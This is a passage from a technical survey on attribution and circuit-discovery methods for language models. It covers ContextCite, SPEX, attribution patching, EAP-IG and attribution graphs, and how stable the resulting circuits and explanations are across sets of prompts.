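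Their remedy is to put interacting features in the same group instead of splitting the inputs into segments. Which works better depends on the model. For $f = x_1x_2$, grouping the two features removes the problem completely, whereas splitting the inputs would take many segments. In the model with the switch, $X_6$ interacts with all four of $X_1$ to $X_4$, so the five would have to form one group. The tests would then agree, but the explanation would only show that these five features together produced the output, which is much less useful than an explanation for each of two segments.

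Where interactions remain, Shanklin and colleagues argue that no fidelity test is correct for all purposes, and that the choice of test should depend on the claim being tested. Deleting features tests whether the model depends on them, while keeping only those features tests whether they are enough to produce the output. By the same reasoning, an explanation of working days should be tested with perturbations drawn from working days, since including weekends would penalise it for behaviour outside its scope.

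## Averaging attributions over sets of prompts in language models

A large language model reads a prompt and produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Here, a segment is a set of prompts for one task, such as completing sentences with "is" or "are". LIME's approach is easy to apply to a single prompt, because an analyst can delete parts of it and measure how the answer's probability changes. Pooling the results across prompts is harder, since the twelfth sentence of one article has no counterpart in another. Researchers therefore usually pool scores for the model's internal components, which are the same for every prompt.

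### Deleting sentences from one prompt

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, explain which parts of a supplied text led a model to its answer. Their method splits the text into $d$ sources, usually sentences, and deletes random subsets of them. For each subset it computes $p(v)$, the probability that the model would still give its original answer, where $v_j$ is 1 if source $j$ remains and 0 otherwise. It then fits a linear surrogate with the lasso:

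$$\log\frac{p(v)}{1-p(v)} \approx b + \sum_{j=1}^{d} w_j v_j$$

The left side can take any value, which suits a linear model better than a probability between 0 and 1. The weights $w_j$ are the attributions. In one example, the text had 98 sentences and the method used 32 deletions. Ordinary least squares can't determine 98 weights from 32 observations, but the lasso can find a good solution if only a few sentences matter. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that this is typically the case. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same surrogate to single tokens.

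Unlike LIME, ContextCite has no kernel. It weights every subset equally, and a typical subset leaves out half the text. The attribution weights therefore describe how much a sentence matters when many others are missing.

The attributions also show what caused an answer, which may differ from what supports it. If the model misreads a sentence, that sentence should get a high weight even if it contradicts the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used the attributions to find text that an attacker had planted to control the response.

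### Adding interactions

A linear surrogate can't show how sentences work together. Suppose the left side of the formula rises by 4 in two different situations:

| Sentences kept | Both are needed | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| First only | 0 | 4 |
| Second only | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

Without the lasso penalty, the surrogates for the two situations differ only in their intercepts. In both, each sentence gets a weight of 2 and the surrogate explains two thirds of the variance.

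*SPEX* (2025) adds terms for combinations of features and can handle more than 1,000 features. It writes the output for a set $S$ of kept features as

$$f(S) = \sum_{T} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}F(T)$$

where $F(T)$ measures the joint effect of the features in $T$. For the pair of sentences, this is +1 when both are needed and −1 when either is enough. SPEX assumes that few of these terms are large, which lets it search for them without trying every combination. Even so, it needs about 20,000 model calls for interactions of up to five features among 100.

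Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce this number about tenfold with similar fidelity. They noticed that when a large group of features interacts, its smaller subgroups usually interact too. Gradient-boosted trees are good at learning such patterns, so ProxySPEX fits them to the model's outputs and extracts the interactions from the trees. On four datasets, its predictions for new deletions were about 15% to 25% more accurate than those of a linear lasso surrogate with the same number of calls. More calls barely improved the linear surrogate, because its remaining error came from interactions.

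The method still needs far more model calls than ContextCite. The tests used between $2n\log_2 n$ and $8n\log_2 n$ calls for $n$ features, or about 1,300 to 5,200 for 98 sentences, compared with ContextCite's 32. The explanation is also long, since it needs about 200 terms to keep its full fidelity. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) describes such combinations of words as hard for researchers to interpret. It adds that the human annotations used to check SPEX list the relevant words but not how they combine.

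### Scoring components instead of words

A transformer, the usual type of language model, consists of attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. A circuit is a set of these components and their connections that carries out a task. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2025) count 32,491 connections, or edges, in GPT-2 Small and 386,713 in a version of Llama with about a billion parameters.

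The most direct way to score a component is activation patching. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of "The keys on the table", which should be followed by "are", and "The key on the table", which should be followed by "is". An analyst runs the model on the second prompt but gives one component the activation it had on the first, then measures how far the output moves towards "are". This takes a separate run for every component on every prompt.

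Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once. Let $M$ be the output measure, for example the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". If $a_i(x)$ is the activation of component $i$ on prompt $x$, and $x'$ is the altered prompt, the score is

$$s_i(x) = \nabla_{a_i} M(x') \cdot \bigl(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\bigr)$$

This is the output's slope multiplied by the change in activation. Averaging over the $n$ prompts for a task gives

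$$\bar s_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} s_i(x_k)$$

and the analyst keeps the components or edges with the largest absolute averages.

The average can cancel in the way described earlier for segments. A common test task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", where the answer is "Mary". Suppose one head always favours the second name, and another weakly favours the right answer:

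| Component | Answer named first | Answer named second | Mean of an equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-name head | $-0.5 \times 4 = -2$ | $0.5 \times 4 = 2$ | 0 |
| Weak general head | $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ | $0.2 \times 2 = 0.4$ | 0.4 |

The second-name head has five times the weak head's effect on every prompt, but a circuit limited to one head would leave it out. If the answer is the second name in a share $q$ of the prompts, the second-name head's average attribution is $2(2q-1)$. It ranks below the weak head whenever $q$ is between 40% and 60%, so the explanation depends on the analyst's mix of prompts. Taking absolute values before averaging would prevent this.

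### Errors in the first-order estimate

The formula assumes that the output responds linearly to the component. If $M = a^2$ and the activation goes from 1 to 3, the slope at 1 is 2, so the formula estimates an effect of $2 \times 2 = 4$, while the true effect is 8. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) add the second-order term $\frac{1}{2}\delta^\top H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. In the example, this term equals the missing 4. For large changes, they split the path into several steps and correct each one.

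They compared the estimates with activation patching on the five components with the largest true effects. The average error of the first-order formula, as a share of the range of true effects, was between 7% and 69% depending on the model and task. Some of the results were:

| Model and task | First-order | Second-order | Second-order, five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18% | 12% | 3% |
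| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 20% | 8% | 4% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22% | 47% | 18% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 69% | 66% | 64% |

On the names task in GPT-2, the correction affects which heads enter the circuit. One head ranked 7th by true effect but 27th by attribution patching, too low for a circuit of 20 heads, and the correction moved it up to 12th. The 64% error in the last row of the table is puzzling, because the estimate should approach the true effect with enough steps. The cause may be very abrupt responses or a problem the theory doesn't cover.

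A more common remedy is EAP-IG, which scores edges and averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) explains that this helps when the output is flat at one prompt but changes further along the path. Adding prompts does not necessarily reduce any of these errors, because the output may curve the same way on all of them.

### Resampled and reworded prompts

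Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much circuits depend on the choice of prompts. In GPT-2 Small, they calculated the exact effect of each edge on each prompt. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. With first-order estimates, it often exceeded the mean.

They then drew 100 new samples of prompts, with replacement, and repeated the whole search with EAP-IG. They also tried newly generated prompts and paraphrases. The averages over three language models were:

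| Change to the prompts | Jaccard index of the edges | Prompts where circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled | 0.56 | 44% |
| Newly generated | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.80 | 15% |

Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the "is" or "are" task, so the rows cover different tasks and don't show that rewording matters less than resampling. Some circuits were also small, with between 3 and 33 edges in one of the Llama models. Two circuits with ten edges each that share seven have an index of only 0.54, so a low index may reflect a few edges near the cut-off. Méloux and colleagues suggest an index of 0.8 under resampling as a provisional minimum for calling a circuit stable.

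The pooling rule can matter more than the sample. When circuits for one task on that Llama model were compared with a reference circuit, using the median of the scores instead of their sum reduced the index from 0.57 to 0.09.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) reduces the sensitivity to resampling with a better score, CEAP. Suppose an activation rises by 3 in the first half of the path between two prompts, where the output's slope is 1, and by 1 in the second half, where the slope is 0, so the output rises by 3. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 4 by the average slope of 0.5 and gets 2. CEAP multiplies the change in each half by the slope in that half, adds the results and gets 3. Across four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's.

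Rewording a prompt could still change its circuit. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts in the "is" or "are" task, written in several sentence templates. In GPT-2 Small, the templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase a task in endless ways.

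### Different edges, same computation

Low overlap between circuits doesn't prove that a model works differently on two sets of prompts. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a task that only requires copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The sets of prompts differed in how common their tokens were, and the circuits differed too, but each circuit worked broadly across all the sets. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most sets recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Apparently, several routes through a network can do the same job, and small differences in the data determine which one the search keeps.

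A better test is whether a circuit found on one set of prompts works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tried this on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three people:

| Outcome | Pairs | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both circuits transfer | 43 | 0.54 |
| Only one transfers | 86 | 0.55 |
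| Neither transfers | 7 | 0.45 |

Edge overlap barely distinguishes the first two outcomes. The two results are compatible because only some changes of wording alter the computation, and Makou and colleagues varied only the tokens, while Rai and colleagues also varied syntax and complexity.

Rai and colleagues also showed that a pooled circuit can score well while mixing two computations. They used addition and a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the object in one of them. A fidelity of 1 means that the circuit reproduces the model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. With 5% of the edges of Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

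| Prompts used to find the circuit | Fidelity on addition | Fidelity on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mix | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Of the edges in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 70% in only one, and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit is largely a combination of the other two, but its high fidelity does not show this.

As a remedy, Rai and colleagues cluster the prompts by their edge scores before averaging, much as the methods described earlier cluster SHAP values. Clustering separated prompts from different tasks perfectly. Within tasks, it helped mainly with the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. Four of these gave clusters whose circuits clearly covered different variants, and a fifth showed a weaker pattern, compared with two of the seven under random grouping. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not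 consistently better than random grouping, even though they had supplied the number of variants.

### Does the average explain a single prompt?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, took the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 prompts and defined the task's circuit as those that appeared for at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG scores, they found:

| Unit | Share of a single prompt's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit |
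|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Single neurons in MLP blocks | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The first column gives medians across models and tasks. The second compares the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the other tasks' circuits. Heads and blocks recur from prompt to prompt, but mostly because every task requires them, so a pooled list of them covers most single prompts without revealing much about the task. Neurons are specific to a task, but few recur, so a pooled list of them misses most of what matters for any one prompt. In one model, sparse autoencoder features behaved much like neurons.

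When Wu and Barez kept 1,000 edges of GPT-2 Small on the names task, circuits found from single prompts recovered less than half of the model's performance on those prompts, while a pooled circuit recovered about 65% over the dataset. Averaging probably removed noise from the edge scores. However, the comparison favors the pooled circuit, because overshooting on one prompt can offset a shortfall on another in a dataset total.

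On multiple-choice astronomy questions, EAP-IG applied to a single question needed about 26% of the edges of a small Llama model to beat a random choice of edges. Wu and Barez noticed that a circuit found on a paraphrase sometimes explained the original question better than the question's own circuit. Their sampling methods, which build on this observation, recovered about 60% of performance on a typical exam question with 1.3% of the edges. The paraphrases resemble LIME's perturbations, except that they are natural sentences with the same meaning as the original question.

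Fidelity scores for single prompts also need care. For one prompt, Wu and colleagues found an error of 0.27 with 31 edges and about 80 with a larger circuit. The score divides by the full model's own effect, so it becomes very large when that effect is close to zero. For this reason, Wu and Barez use a score limited to values between 0 and 1.

### Attribution graphs and attempts to merge them

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which explain one prompt at a time. They replace the model's MLP blocks with transcoders, networks trained to imitate a block using a small number of active features. As *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains, the method then freezes the attention patterns and other nonlinear parts at their values for the prompt. What remains is linear, so the effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is

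$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$ and $w_{s \to t}$ is the total weight of the paths between them. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) prunes the graph to the features that account for 80% of the effect on the output and the edges that account for 95% of the edge effects.

Like LIME, this gives a linear model that holds near one input. Unlike LIME, it needs no kernel width or random perturbations, because the weights come directly from the network. But the graph describes a substitute for the language model, and Wu and Barez warn that such substitutes often fail to reproduce the original's activations. Freezing the attention patterns also means the graph doesn't explain why a head attends to one word rather than another.

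A single graph still has too many features to read easily. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automate grouping related features and labelling the groups. The second tests only one model and ignores where in the network and the prompt each feature occurs. Both shorten the explanation of one prompt but don't extend it to others.

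*ADAG* (2026) pools across prompts by tracing a whole dataset of questions about capitals and sorting the features into 64 groups according to what affects them and what they affect. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) instead counts how often each feature appears in the graphs of 100 prompts about the same concept. The graphs differed at the periphery but shared a core of features, most clearly for toxicity and sentiment, less so for reasoning. Counting appearances avoids cancellation, but it discards the direction of each effect and the connections between features.

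Another option is to represent each group of prompts with one real circuit, which avoids a blend that matches no actual prompt. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) trace what causes each attention head to attend where it does, using one run of the model per prompt. They cluster the circuits by overlap and, from each cluster, they keep the circuit closest on average to the others.

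On the names task, the prompts formed two clusters in GPT-2 Small, depending on whether the answer came first or second. In Pythia-160M, they formed many smaller clusters based on wording. In both of GPT-2 Small's clusters, the same head passed the answer to the output, but it received sharply different signals. When the answer came second, the signal marked it as the second item in a pair. When the answer came first, the head relied on more general cues about sentence structure. A list of important heads would not show this difference. Another language model wrote the descriptions of these signals, and Franco and colleagues consider them suggestive, not conclusive.
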